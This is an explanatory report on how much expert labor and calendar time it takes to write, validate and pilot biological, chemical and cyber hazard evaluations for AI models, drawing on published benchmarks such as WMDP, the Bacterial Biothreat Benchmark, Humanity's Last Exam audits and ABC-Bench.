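# The expert labor and calendar time needed to build biological, chemical and cyber hazard evaluations

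## What a hazard evaluation contains and who builds it

A hazard evaluation is a structured test of whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system could help someone cause serious biological, chemical or cyber harm. It consists of items, each of which is a question or task with an answer key or scoring rule. AI companies, government institutes and nonprofit laboratories build these tests. Many items require the expertise of a working virologist or a professional security tester, so people with that training write and check them.

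The results inform decisions about releasing a model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, reports in *Frontier Capability Assessments* that some companies specify in advance which capabilities would pose an intolerable risk without safeguards. One example is the ability to help people with basic technical training make a biological weapon. Evaluations test for those capabilities, and the results influence which safeguards the company adds.

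Running an existing evaluation is fairly quick. The Forum says that mostly automated comparisons between models take days, and that closer testing with expert review takes a few days to a couple of weeks. Evaluators' access to a model before release can be short. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, had two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from April 2 to April 9, 2026, and tested them with written questions and tool-based tasks. Specialists need to have written the tests before such a short access period begins, so most of the labor comes long before the model arrives.

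### Four forms of evaluation

Written question sets are the simplest form of hazard evaluation. Some, such as the multiple-choice set WMDP, test knowledge related to weapons and cyberattacks. Others test troubleshooting. ProtocolQA, for example, has 82 questions based on published laboratory protocols in which a step has been altered or left out, and the test-taker must say what needs correcting (*Code World Model Preparedness Report*, 2026). Question sets are attractive partly because a team of domain experts puts in a short burst of effort and every later run is cheap, according to *Long-Form Tasks*, which Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink wrote for the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Their own long-form items require a complete experimental plan, which a human expert might need several hours to write. Software scores the plan against an expert-written marking guide, or rubric.

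In multi-step tasks, the model uses software tools to produce something that works. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) has three such tasks in molecular biology, one of which is to write a program for a liquid-handling robot. Software checks the result against fixed criteria. To obtain a human baseline, the team recruited biologists with programming skills to attempt the same tasks, allowing them up to five hours per task. The attempts took 175 person-hours in all.

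Cyber evaluations are either capture-the-flag challenges or cyber ranges. A capture-the-flag challenge is a self-contained hacking puzzle, solved by recovering a hidden string. A cyber range is a larger test, a simulated network on which a model can attempt a long attack without touching real systems. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete one range, whose 32 steps run from first reconnaissance to control of a company network. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts in April 2026.

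An uplift study measures people instead of models, comparing a group that has a model's help with one that has only other sources, usually the internet. The largest biology example here, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), followed 153 novices who worked in a laboratory over eight weeks, after four hours of training in using language models. One of the researchers wrote in a post for METR (2026), an AI evaluation nonprofit, that they ran the trial because OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but it was still unclear whether a novice could turn such help into working experiments.

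Human studies can reuse tasks from existing evaluations. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports on two groups of novices, 10 without a science background and 47 with one, who worked on computer-based tasks from evaluations including ABC-Bench. The researchers did not have to write the tasks, but the group of 10 still needed two months to work through its share.

The Frontier Model Forum also counts red-team exercises as a separate method. A red-teamer plays an adversary and adapts to the model's replies, so experts spend most of their time on each run and less on writing a fixed set of test items.

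### Who does the work

The roles below recur across the four forms, though a small project may give several of them to one person.

| Role | Work | Domain specialist needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modeler | Sets out who might cause harm, by what route, and where a model's help would count | Yes, or works beside one |
| Author | Writes the item and its answer key or rubric | Yes |
| Validator | Checks another person's item for correctness, clarity or sensitivity | Yes |
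| Pilot participant | Attempts draft items before anyone relies on them | For an expert baseline, yes; for a study of novices, no |
| Grader | Scores open answers, or checks the software that scores them | For open answers, yes |
| Environment engineer | Builds the tools, computers and networks in which the model works | In cyber, yes; in biology, a programmer with a biologist at hand |
| Security reviewer | Decides what an item could reveal and who may see it | Yes, or works beside one |
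| Project manager | Recruits, contracts, schedules and tracks each item | No |

Grading is the easiest role to hand to software when the answer is multiple-choice or a hidden string, but open answers are harder to grade. Pencharz and colleagues report that two human experts marked down more than 70% of a sample of plans that AISI's software had judged workable. The models dated from 2024, but part of the difference came from a disagreement over the rubric, which required each plan to name a particular component. The software accepted generic ones. Someone with domain knowledge had to discover this and decide whether to keep the requirement.

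Environment engineers are also scarce. A realistic cyber range needs several operating systems, firewalls between machines and working defensive monitoring. Ghanem (2025) observes in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that the people who can build one are mostly busy defending real networks of the same kind.

Authors should not validate their own items, even if a project combines other roles. An author who rereads a question knows what it was supposed to mean and fills in missing details without noticing. If the author misunderstands the procedure, the answer key and the recheck will both contain the error. *LifeSciBench* (Liu, Ho and colleagues), a general set of 750 life-science tasks with no hazard focus, separated the jobs on a large scale. 173 scientists wrote the tasks, and each task went through at least two rounds of expert review. Then 453 scientists who had not written any of the tasks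 rated the result.

### One item from brief to acceptance

An invented item might concern a routine procedure in which biologists sort pieces of DNA by size. An electric current draws the pieces through a slab of gel, and a stain then makes the DNA glow under a lamp.

The threat modeler believes that beginners fail more often at troubleshooting than at looking up facts, and wants items that test troubleshooting. These items can use a harmless procedure, since troubleshooting one takes much the same skill as troubleshooting a hazardous one. The project manager then writes a brief for one short-answer question on a common failure.

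To write a question, a molecular biologist starts from a published protocol and removes the step that adds the stain. In the draft, a student runs a gel, switches on the lamp and sees nothing, not even in the lane that holds the size markers. The test-taker has to explain what went wrong, and the correct answer is that no stain was added.

Two validators answer the question before they look at the key. One gives the same answer as the key. The other answers that the student connected the current the wrong way round and the DNA ran off the near end of the gel, which fits the facts just as well. The author therefore adds to the question that a colored tracking dye had moved two-thirds of the way down the gel in the expected direction. This rules out both a reversed current and a run that went on too long.

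The security reviewer has little to check in this item, because any textbook covers its content. An item about a dangerous pathogen might not pass this review. The review comes before the pilot because the pilot shows the item to more people.

In the pilot, three biologists who haven't seen the item attempt it under a time limit, an engineer runs it on several models, and a grader marks the answers. All the models and two of the biologists answer correctly, and the models' results place it among the easy items. The third biologist blames a faulty lamp, which the grader can't mark wrong because the item doesn't rule it out. The item's author adds a sentence saying that another gel shows up normally under the same lamp. A validator rereads the item, and the project manager accepts it into the final set.

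Some projects don't put every item through every step. OpenAI describes a similar sequence for its biology benchmark GeneBench-Pro: a runnable draft, review, trials on AI agents, expert review and revision. However, it sent only 82 of the 129 questions to outside experts.

### Labor, calendar time, yield and the critical path

Labor is the hours people work, and calendar time is those hours plus the waiting between them. The figures below, like the item, are invented and only show how much labor and calendar time can differ.

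| Step | People | Hours worked | Working days, waiting included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | Threat modeler, project manager | 0.5 | 1 |
| Draft | Author | 3 | 3 |
| Check | Two validators | 2 | 7 |
| Revision | Author | 1 | 3 |
| Security review | Security reviewer | 0.5 | 4 |
| Pilot | Three participants, engineer, grader | 2 | 6 |
| Last correction and acceptance | Author, validator, project manager | 1 | 1 |
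| Total | | 10 | 25 |

Ten hours of labor on one item have taken five weeks. Most of the delay comes from waiting for validators who have other jobs, a reviewer with a queue, and participants who are free only on certain days. A hundred such items need a hundred times the labor but less than a hundred times the calendar time, because they can wait in the same queues together.

Some of the hundred drafts will fail the checks. Yield is the share of drafted items that pass and enter the final set. If 100 drafts produce 60 accepted items, the yield is 60%, and a project that needs 60 items has to commission 100. Any costing formula must therefore divide by the yield. If every draft took its full ten hours, each accepted item would require nearly 17 hours of work. The figure is lower if validators reject weak drafts early.

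The critical path is the chain of dependent steps whose total length sets the earliest finishing date. Suppose authors need six weeks to write a set while the project manager spends four weeks recruiting validators. Checking the full set takes three weeks and cannot start until both are done, so the work can finish in week nine at the earliest. Recruiting validators in two weeks instead of four would not change that date. But if their contracts take eight weeks, the earliest finish moves to week eleven, and hiring more authors would not make it any sooner.

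### Why published labor figures are scarce

Real numbers for such tables are hard to find, partly because some details are deliberately withheld. Biological evaluations can contain information hazards, meaning true information that could help someone cause harm if it spread. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, an issue brief from March 2025, reserves in-depth evaluation methods for trusted networks and places private datasets in the most restricted tier.

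Open projects also tend to report the number of people and items but not the hours worked, so secrecy is only part of the explanation. The dataset summary for LifeSciBench lists its 173 writers, 453 reviewers and 19,020 scoring criteria, but not the time spent or the number of drafts rejected. The 175 hours given for ABC-Bench are the time people spent attempting the tasks, not the time it took to write them.

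The nearest thing to a common rule on disclosure is STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological question sets and tasks. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, drew it up with advice from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society. It has 28 criteria for model reports, the documents in which developers publish their safety tests. Each criterion earns a full point, half a point or nothing. Among other things, STREAM asks developers to disclose:

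- the threat the evaluation addresses, and one example item with an answer, redacted if necessary;
- the number of items, and the qualifications of whoever wrote the answer key or rubric;
- any independent check of the key, and what happened to ambiguous questions;
- for human graders, their number, their recruitment and how far they agreed;
- for a human baseline, who took part, how long they were allowed and how long a typical question took them;
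- how much time the safety team had to consider the results before release.

A developer can withhold sensitive details and still get credit if an independent body, such as a government AI institute, sees them and says so in the report.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the STREAM standard to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reports fell well short of the standard. All three predate STREAM, and they were among the most detailed of their time. Seven of the 23 criteria in the comparison were not met by any of the reports, including the request for an example item. The Claude report included results from a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons, but readers could not tell whether those questions called for recalling facts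 or for planning.

A developer could comply fully with STREAM without reporting how much labor an evaluation took. STREAM covers the time baseline participants spent on a typical question, but not the hours that authors and validators put in, and it covers discarded questions only if they were dropped for ambiguity. Its first version also leaves out cyber evaluations and uplift studies. McCaslin and colleagues wanted to spare developers unnecessary work, and noted that a few sentences would satisfy many of the criteria. Reporting author and validator hours would add only one more sentence. Until developers have to report those hours, estimates of writing and checking time rest on the few projects that chose to publish theirs.

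## Writing the biology and chemistry questions

Choosing a threat model and dividing it into skills takes few hours but largely determines how many questions the project has to write. Most of the labor comes later, when authors draft questions, screen them, and repair or discard the ones that fail.

### Choosing a threat model and dividing it into skills

A threat model starts with an attacker, and the questions depend heavily on the attacker's skill. A state laboratory would ask a model about advanced techniques, while a small group of beginners would ask about basic ones. Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025) argue in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* that earlier question sets concentrated on advanced threats. They think beginners are more likely to attempt an attack and have more to gain from a model's help. Their Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark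 covers attackers at several skill levels.

The team also has to decide how close the questions should come to real hazards. The questions in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) test knowledge that leads up to hazardous knowledge, borders on it or forms one component of it. In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) argue that a model's score on stand-in questions about common pathogens may be a poor guide to its score on questions about dangerous, controlled ones, because scientists publish less about laboratory work with the dangerous ones.

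Some evidence supports using stand-ins for real agents. Li and colleagues tested two open models on 122 biology questions that they had withheld as too sensitive, and both models scored about as well on these as on the public questions. But the models were small by current standards and every question was multiple-choice, so the result may not hold for troubleshooting or planning. Using real agents avoids this doubt, but each question then needs a stricter security review.

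Specialists then divide the threat model into skills that questions can test. For the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark, ten biosecurity specialists helped draw up nine broad categories with 27 subdivisions, then identified 117 tasks within them. The team asked for tasks that would stay relevant for at least five years, so the structure would not need frequent rewriting.

Ackerman and colleagues argue that a long, unsorted list of questions can hide a risk. A model that answers only a quarter of the list looks weak, but those answers might together give fairly complete guidance on one task. Sorting the questions by task would reveal this, but it also makes the set larger because each task needs several questions. The finished benchmark has 1,010 prompts, an average of between eight and nine per task. At that rate, ten more tasks would require nearly ninety more accepted prompts.

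Gaps in coverage take a lot of extra work to fix when they are found late. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes 542 prompts that test whether models refuse dangerous biology requests and answer harmless ones. After specialists had written and approved a first set, the team checked it for missing themes and types of biological agent. Filling the gaps took a second round of writing, and the new prompts went through the same three rounds of expert review as the first set.

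### Recruiting authors, drafting and screening

Projects differ in whom they accept as question writers. *LABBench2* (2026), a general biology benchmark, used contractors who had or were pursuing a doctorate in biology or a related field. For the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark, eight of the fifteen people who wrote the initial questions were not specialists. Most of them were graduate students or people of similar ability, and the team wanted them because they would ask what a beginner would ask. Non-specialists are easier to find, but they can't write an answer key.

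The time a draft takes depends on what the writer must supply with the question. A refusal test like BioTIER needs a prompt and a decision about whether the model should answer it. For each research problem in *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the writer also produced a full solution and a ten-point marking guide. These problems, in physics, chemistry and biology, are meant to take a scientist at least three to five hours to solve.

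Clear instructions can prevent some later repairs to questions. The contractors for *LABBench2* had to make sure that only the intended source contained the answer and that no other source contradicted it. If a question was about a figure, only that figure could contain the answer. They worked on a web platform that tracked each question through writing, review and revision.

Screening against web search removes questions that would not show what a model adds. Someone tries to find each answer online within a time limit set by the project. A five-minute search will remove only questions with an obvious source, while an hour per draft could be a third of the time it takes to write one. Screening against current models needs little specialist time if software can compare the model's answer with the answer key. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) ran every proposed question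 on leading models first, and human reviewers saw only the questions that the models got wrong.

An author can revise or discard a failed draft. Revision makes sense if the idea is sound but the wording is at fault. It is harder to justify if the answer is easy to find, because the author would need a different question.

Since few projects publish their hours, the figures below are assumptions for a set of short-answer troubleshooting questions, with ten authors.

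| Step | Main choice | Specialist hours |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Which attackers, and how close to real hazards | 40 in all (five people for a day) |
| List of skills | How many skills, and how many items for each | 60 in all |
| Recruiting | Specialists only, or beginners too | 4 per author, for judging a sample and briefing |
| Drafting | Short answer, marking guide or data file | 3 per draft |
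| Model screen | Whether to drop what models solve | Close to 0 if software marks the answers |
| Web search | How long the searcher gets | 0.5 per draft |
| Revision | Repair or discard | 1 per revised draft |

The first three steps take 140 hours in total, just under one person-month. Only the remaining steps take longer as the number of drafts grows.

### What WMDP cost

WMDP is one of the few hazard benchmarks with a published cost. Li and colleagues spent more than $200,000 on its 4,157 multiple-choice questions, or about $48 each. The questions cover biology (1,520), chemistry (412) and cybersecurity (2,225). Academics and technical consultants wrote them from threat models for the three fields.

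At least two experts from different organizations checked every question for quality. Experts also flagged questions they considered sensitive, and the team dropped these at once. Most of the concern was about biology and chemistry, so two further experts judged whether each question in those fields revealed sensitive information. The team removed 122 biology questions as sensitive and kept them as a private test set. Outside lawyers helped assess whether publication would comply with US export controls.

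Checking the questions must have taken up much of the $200,000 budget. Every question had two quality checks, and the 1,932 biology and chemistry questions also had two sensitivity checks, for a total of at least 12,178 readings. At five minutes per reading, that would take about 1,015 hours, or nearly seven person-months. At an assumed $100 an hour, it would use about half the budget. The other half would pay for about 14 minutes of writing per question.

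Fourteen minutes is plausible for a multiple-choice question about a fact the author already knows. But the published total may leave out salaried academics' time, in which case the real cost was higher. Ackerman and colleagues count 1,273 biology questions in the set, so it seems to have shrunk after its first release, which would slightly raise the cost per question.

Harder questions cost more to produce than WMDP's. WMDP questions did not have to be difficult to answer with a web search, and Li and colleagues say that some of the biology they cover is easy to find online. They also needed no marking guide because they were multiple-choice. A FrontierScience research problem needs a solution and a marking guide, and at least two independent experts review it. If just one person tested such a problem by solving it from scratch, three hours at $100 an hour would cost $300, six times the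 price of a finished WMDP question.

Knowledge questions that take little expert labor to write can help to clear a weak model, but they reveal less about a strong one. Li and colleagues reason that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, while a model with a high score may still be unable to combine its knowledge into a working plan. Models already scored highly on parts of WMDP in 2024. Developers who want to know what a strong model can do need the kinds of item that take more expert labor.

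### Seven thousand candidates for the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark

The Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark, published in December 2025, gives unusually full figures on rejected drafts. The first round of work collected "queries", the questions an attacker might need answered, and the second turned queries into prompts worded for a model.

Seven specialists and eight non-specialists wrote the queries. Each of the 117 tasks went to at least three of them, including at least one specialist. Tasks where the experts expected a model to help most went to five people. Each writer aimed for roughly 5 to 15 queries per task, and together they produced 2,991, about 200 per writer.

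The researchers kept 1,361 of these, a yield of 46%. They cut or set aside four kinds of query:

- queries that a person could easily answer without an AI tool, or that made no sense;
- queries that meant the same as another one, which they merged or dropped;
- questions about terrorism in general, which they saved for other evaluations;
- queries so specific that they were really prompts, which they held back for the next round.

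Ackerman and colleagues do not report how many queries were removed for each reason, or how long the writing took. If each query took five minutes to write, the fifteen writers spent about 250 hours in total, or 11 minutes for each query that was kept.

*Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II* (Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues, 2025) describes a second round that gathered over 7,000 candidate prompts. People wrote some through a website, red-teamers contributed others, and the team found more in existing question sets. The team removed duplicates, tested whether each remaining prompt could reveal uplift over ordinary search tools, and then ran general quality checks. The final set has 1,010 prompts, about 14% of the candidates.

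The 14% yield is a poor basis for planning a project that pays specialists to write finished questions. Three sources covering the same 117 tasks were bound to overlap, and removing a duplicate takes little work. Some candidates came from existing sets and took almost no work to write. The prompts also have no answer keys, which saved writing time but meant that 15 specialists had to grade the model's answers in the pilot. The 46% yield for queries is a better guide to how much survives when people write short questions from a brief, though queries have no answer keys either.

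### Items per author, and the missing hours

Specialists write fewer items each when the items are more elaborate. Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) report in *BioSecBench-Refusal* that 14 specialists wrote 107 items, an average of fewer than eight each. The benchmark tests whether AI agents refuse dangerous research requests while still doing legitimate work. Most items come with a data file, such as a sequence or a protein structure, that the agent must analyze.

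For 61 of the items, the author adapted an analysis from a published study and cited the study. The other 46 are fictional requests whose hazard becomes clear only after someone works through the attached data. For these, the author had to prepare a file as well as a question, and make sure the wording didn't reveal the hazard. Other team members then reviewed each item for technical accuracy.

The table compares this with other sets whose authors have published a headcount. The last column divides items by authors.

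| Set | What the author supplies | Authors | Items | Items per author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterial Biothreat queries | A one-line question | 15 | 2,991 drafted | 199 |
| BioTIER | A prompt and its risk category | 15 | 542 | 36 |
| LabOPBench | A laboratory decision with its evidence | 22 | 756 | 34 |
| FrontierScience, Olympiad | A hard problem with a short answer | 42 | Over 500 | 12 |
| BioSecBench-Refusal | A task, usually with a data file | 14 | 107 | 8 |
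| FrontierScience, Research | A problem, solution and marking guide | 45 | Over 200 | 4 or 5 |
| LifeSciBench | A task and its scoring criteria | 173 | 750 | 4 |

The pattern is consistent with data files and marking guides taking time, but items per author is a poor proxy for hours worked. Wintermute and colleagues don't report authoring hours. An item took about five hours if each of their 14 authors worked one 37.5-hour week, and about twenty if each worked a month. A project that needs many specialties might also recruit many authors and ask each for only a few items.

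Figures for calendar time are only a little easier to find. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* mentions three months spent finalizing the evaluation and writing the paper, a period that doesn't include the main rounds of question writing.

One explicit estimate of writing time comes from outside hazard testing. *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026) estimates that a doctoral student would need about six months of full-time work to build and run a multiple-choice test. About eight weeks would go to writing and reviewing the questions, ten to finding and preparing source material, and eight to designing the scoring and analyzing the results. The estimate is a rough comparison for a version that AI tools completed in ten days, so it is less reliable than a record of hours worked. Still, it suggests that a budget based on writing hours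 alone would miss most of the work.

Chemistry evaluations are less well documented than biology ones. WMDP has 412 chemistry questions, a tenth of the set, but its price is not broken down by field. The Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark covers only bacteria, and SecureBio lists chemistry among the topics it wants to add to BioTIER. More detailed chemistry figures come from question sets that do not focus on hazards. *LabOPBench* (2026) has 664 questions on organic synthesis and 92 on materials science. Its 22 contributors included eight laboratory specialists as well as doctoral and postdoctoral researchers. A third expert settled serious disagreements, and the team revised or excluded questions that stayed ambiguous.

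A chemistry project can use biology's figures for a first budget, but two differences may matter. Wang and colleagues found it easier in physics and chemistry than in biology to write questions whose answer is a single checkable number or expression, so some chemistry answer keys should take less work. But Li and colleagues found that questions within one chemistry topic, such as synthesis, varied widely in how hazardous they were, so reviewers have to judge each question separately instead of clearing a whole topic at once.

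### How difficulty lowers yield

Many projects drop drafts that current models can already answer. As models improve, authors have to write more drafts to fill the same set, and the number needed can rise quickly. GPQA is a set of multiple-choice science questions written by PhD-level experts. Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA when the set came out in November 2023, and that GPT-5.2 scored 92% two years later. An author who wrote questions of the same difficulty and kept only those the model got wrong would have kept 61% of them with GPT-4 and 8% with GPT-5.2.

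The effect on cost can be worked out from the hours assumed earlier. Suppose an author spends *d* hours on each draft and models fail a share *s* of the drafts. Each draft that the models fail then takes *e* more hours of searching, checking and revision, and a share *c* of those drafts pass. The hours per accepted item are:

*H* = *d* / (*s* × *c*) + *e* / *c*

The table uses *d* = 3 hours, *e* = 3.5 hours (half an hour of web search, two hours of checking by validators and one hour of revision) and *c* = 80%. It gives the labor needed for 100 accepted items, excluding the 140 hours of preparation.

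| Drafts that models fail | Yield | Drafts needed | Hours per accepted item | Person-months for 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | 49% | 205 | 10.5 | 7.0 |
| 30% | 24% | 417 | 16.9 | 11.3 |
| 8% | 6% | 1,563 | 51.3 | 34.2 |

The whole increase comes from drafting, which takes 615 hours in the top row and nearly 4,700 in the bottom one. The remaining work takes about 440 hours in every row, because 125 drafts always pass the model screen. Running the web search before the model screen would add another 720 hours to the bottom row, because someone would have to search for answers to all 1,563 drafts instead of 125.

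Writers can lose less time by reworking drafts that models solve. FrontierScience required an update to an Olympiad question whenever one of OpenAI's internal models answered it correctly. For research problems, writers either discarded or substantially changed any draft on which a model scored highly. In the bottom row of the table, writers spend 37.5 hours for each draft that models fail. If they spent one more hour reworking each draft that models solve, and models then failed a fifth of the reworked drafts, that figure would fall to about 15 hours. Spending longer on the original drafts can also help, but doubling the drafting time lowers the figure only if it more than doubles the share of drafts that models fail.

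Even then, the questions may not stay difficult. GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the published Olympiad questions, although the drafts had been screened against OpenAI's internal models. Some of that score may be due to chance, since a model can miss a question once and answer it correctly on another try, but much of it probably reflects improvement in newer models. The research problems were longer and took more work to write, but GPT-5.2 scored only 25% on them, which left more room to measure improvement.

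Discarding solved questions may be a mistake in a hazard evaluation. A benchmark that ranks models needs questions that some of them fail, but a hazard evaluation tests whether a model can help with a particular skill, and a correct answer is evidence that it can. Removing solved questions makes a model look less capable than it is and can distort comparisons between developers. Wang and colleagues expect their own set to be biased against OpenAI's models for this reason. The Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark took nearly the opposite approach, seeking prompts that draw accurate, detailed answers from a model where ordinary search tools fall short. Better models do not reduce the number of prompts that pass such a screen.

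A project that selects for difficulty will also end up with a larger share of faulty questions. If the answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly appears to fail, so the draft passes the screen. Suppose 10 of 100 drafts have wrong keys and models always miss those. If models fail 61% of the 90 sound drafts, 65 drafts go forward and about 15% of them are faulty. If models fail only 8% of the sound drafts, 17 go forward and more than half are faulty. The 80% pass rate in the example would then be far too optimistic, and validators would spend much of their time finding errors the model screen had missed.

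## Checking the answers and piloting the items on people

If every model fails a draft item, the item may be hard or its answer key may be wrong. Specialists have to work out which before anyone relies on the item. Checking a short question takes an hour or two of specialist time, while piloting a long task on people can take more than fifty hours.

### Faults in an item and how validators find them

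Most of the faults that validators look for fall into four groups.

| Fault | What reveals it | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong key | Validators agree with each other but not with the key | Correct the key |
| Ambiguous question | Validators give different answers, each resting on a different assumption | Add the missing fact |
| Several defensible answers | Published evidence supports an answer that the key rejects | Accept both answers, or narrow the question |
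| Answer available online | A validator or pilot participant finds it by searching | Replace the question |

To find the first three faults, a validator usually answers the question blind, writing down an answer and the reasons for it before seeing the key. Someone who reads the key first may find it convincing and overlook a gap in the question. If the blind answer and the key differ, an adjudicator, usually a third specialist, reads both and decides whether to correct the key, reword the question, accept both answers or drop the item. A reworded question needs another blind answer from someone who hasn't seen it, because new wording can introduce a new fault.

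Blind answers are useful only if validators can usually answer the question. Suppose again that 10 of 100 drafts have wrong keys. Two validators answer every draft blind, and an adjudicator reviews each draft where at least one disagrees with the key. If a validator answers a sound draft correctly with probability *a*, both match its key with probability *a*². The adjudicator receives 90 × (1 − *a*²) sound drafts along with the 10 faulty ones. This calculation assumes validators make mistakes independently and never make the same mistake as the author.

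| Validators' accuracy on sound drafts | Sound drafts sent to the adjudicator | All drafts sent | Share of those with wrong keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 32 | 42 | 24% |
| 50% | 68 | 78 | 13% |
| 22% | 86 | 96 | 10% |

The bottom row is realistic for the hardest biology sets. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports that experts averaged 22% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of troubleshooting questions. Each question lists four to ten statements, and the test-taker must pick all the true ones and no others. When validators score that low, the adjudicator learns almost nothing from a disagreement, since only 10% of the drafts had wrong keys to begin with.

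A project can make such validators more useful by matching each question to a narrow specialty and giving them more time. It can also show validators the answer key after they have answered and ask whether they now accept it. Many will see that they missed something, and the adjudicator can concentrate on the cases where a validator still objects.

The experts in that study had 15 to 30 minutes per question. At half an hour each, two blind answers for 100 drafts take 100 hours. If adjudication also takes half an hour for each draft that needs it, it adds between 21 and 48 hours, so checking 100 short questions takes nearly one person-month before any revision. Longer items take proportionally more time. For 100 problems that each take a scientist three hours to solve, the blind answers alone would take 600 hours, or four person-months.

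### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam shows how many faults can get through a lighter check. It is a general test of expert knowledge, not a hazard evaluation, but it includes many biology and chemistry questions. After screening the questions against models, Phan and colleagues had reviewers spend only a few minutes on each one and did not require them to fully verify the answer.

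In 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching the scientific literature, used AI analysis and human review to compare the biology and chemistry answers in Humanity's Last Exam with published research. It found that about 29% were wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. Scale AI, which had built the exam with the Center for AI Safety, responded with its own checks and put the error rate at 18%. The exam's organizers revised their paper.

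Both companies had a stake in the result. FutureHouse found the errors while testing its own agents on the exam, and Scale AI was checking its own product. Part of the gap may also come from what each counted as an error, since a misleading answer is harder to define than a wrong one. Even at the lower figure of 18% wrong keys, a model that answered every question correctly would score 82%.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a fuller audit that followed in February 2026, covered all 2,500 questions. Most of the team worked at Alibaba, a Chinese technology company that develops its own models. Outside specialists judged the question, the answer key and the worked solution separately. Several models then made eight attempts at each question, and internal experts weighed the specialists' notes against the models' answers. Only 668 questions, or 27%, passed unchanged.

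Two independent teams of experts then proposed corrections for each question that looked repairable. They fixed the question first, then the solution and finally the answer key, because changing a question can change its answer. Neither team could alter what the question tested. An internal expert chose between the two proposals or combined them, and 1,143 questions entered the final set after revision. One of these, a chemistry question, had originally given molecular masses that made its equation impossible to satisfy.

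The other 689 questions stayed unresolved because experts disagreed or nobody available had the right knowledge. Zhai and colleagues published them with a note on the kind of specialist each needs.

The share of wrong keys is lower than 73%, because many revised questions had a fault only in the worked solution, which doesn't affect a model's score, and many unresolved ones may be sound. In biology and medicine, 38% of the questions that failed the first stage had a wrong key and 59% had a correct one. More than 92% of the question texts in that group were sound, so validators in biology gain more from checking answers than from polishing wording. Wording was a bigger problem in chemistry, where only 73% of the question texts that reached this stage were sound.

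Wrong keys had a large effect on scores. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52% on questions where the audit changed the wording or the key, and from 33% to 43% on the whole set. Part of this gain may be circular, because the auditors used models' answers to find suspicious keys and may have caught more errors on questions that models could solve. But experts made the final decisions, and all the models in the comparison scored higher after the audit.

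If the answer key in a hazard evaluation is wrong, the developer may conclude that the model needs fewer safeguards than it does.

Zhai and colleagues don't report hours, but their procedure gives a rough minimum. If one outside specialist and one internal expert read each of the 2,500 questions, that makes 5,000 readings. Two repair teams and an adjudicator then handled each of the 1,143 revised questions, which adds 3,429 more. At an assumed half hour each, the audit took about 4,200 hours (28 person-months), or 1.7 hours per question, close to the two hours of checking assumed in the earlier cost example. If the exam's original reviewers spent five minutes on each question, one pass through the set took about 210 hours.

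Outsiders could audit the exam because its questions are public. Hazard questions that are kept private can't be checked this way, so any errors their validators miss may remain for years.

### Timing specialists on three tasks

Piloting takes far more work when each item is a long task, as in ABC-Bench. Liu and colleagues required participants to have a doctorate in molecular biology, computational biology or a similar field, or equivalent industry experience. They also asked for at least a year of molecular biology or cloning work and two years of Python programming.

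The team checked résumés and paid $200 for each finished task. Participants could search the internet but could not use AI. To enforce the AI ban, the team used screenshots from the freelancing site Upwork and compared submissions with model-written answers.

At 150 hours to the person-month, the participants' 175 hours come to nearly 1.2 person-months for only three tasks, or 58 hours per task. The team analyzed 34 attempts:

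- 12 at designing DNA fragments for routine assembly;
- 9 at programming a liquid-handling robot;
- 13 at a more sensitive design task, whose prompt the team withheld.

Thirty-four attempts at the five-hour limit come to 170 hours, slightly less than the reported 175. The reported total probably also includes time spent on two submissions that the team excluded as incomplete, unless some participants ran over the limit.

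The total leaves out the work of staff, who had to recruit participants, check their qualifications and correct simple programming slips before scoring. Staff also reviewed each submission before the participant could start another task, which must have added waiting time. A participant who used all five hours earned $40 an hour, which is low for a biologist with a doctorate and programming skills, so a project that has to pay the usual rate would need a larger budget for the same hours.

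On average, participants scored 33% on fragment design, 22% on the sensitive task and 20% on the robot task. Every model tested beat the median participant on every task it attempted. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had perfect scores on the robot task, and Claude Opus 4.6 had a perfect score on fragment design, excluding the runs it refused.

The comparison probably makes the specialists look weaker than they are. Biologists normally design DNA fragments with dedicated software or by hand, but ABC-Bench required them to write a program, and several lost marks through coding errors. Liu and colleagues suggest letting people use their normal tools. They also think participants would have done better on later tasks with feedback on earlier ones.

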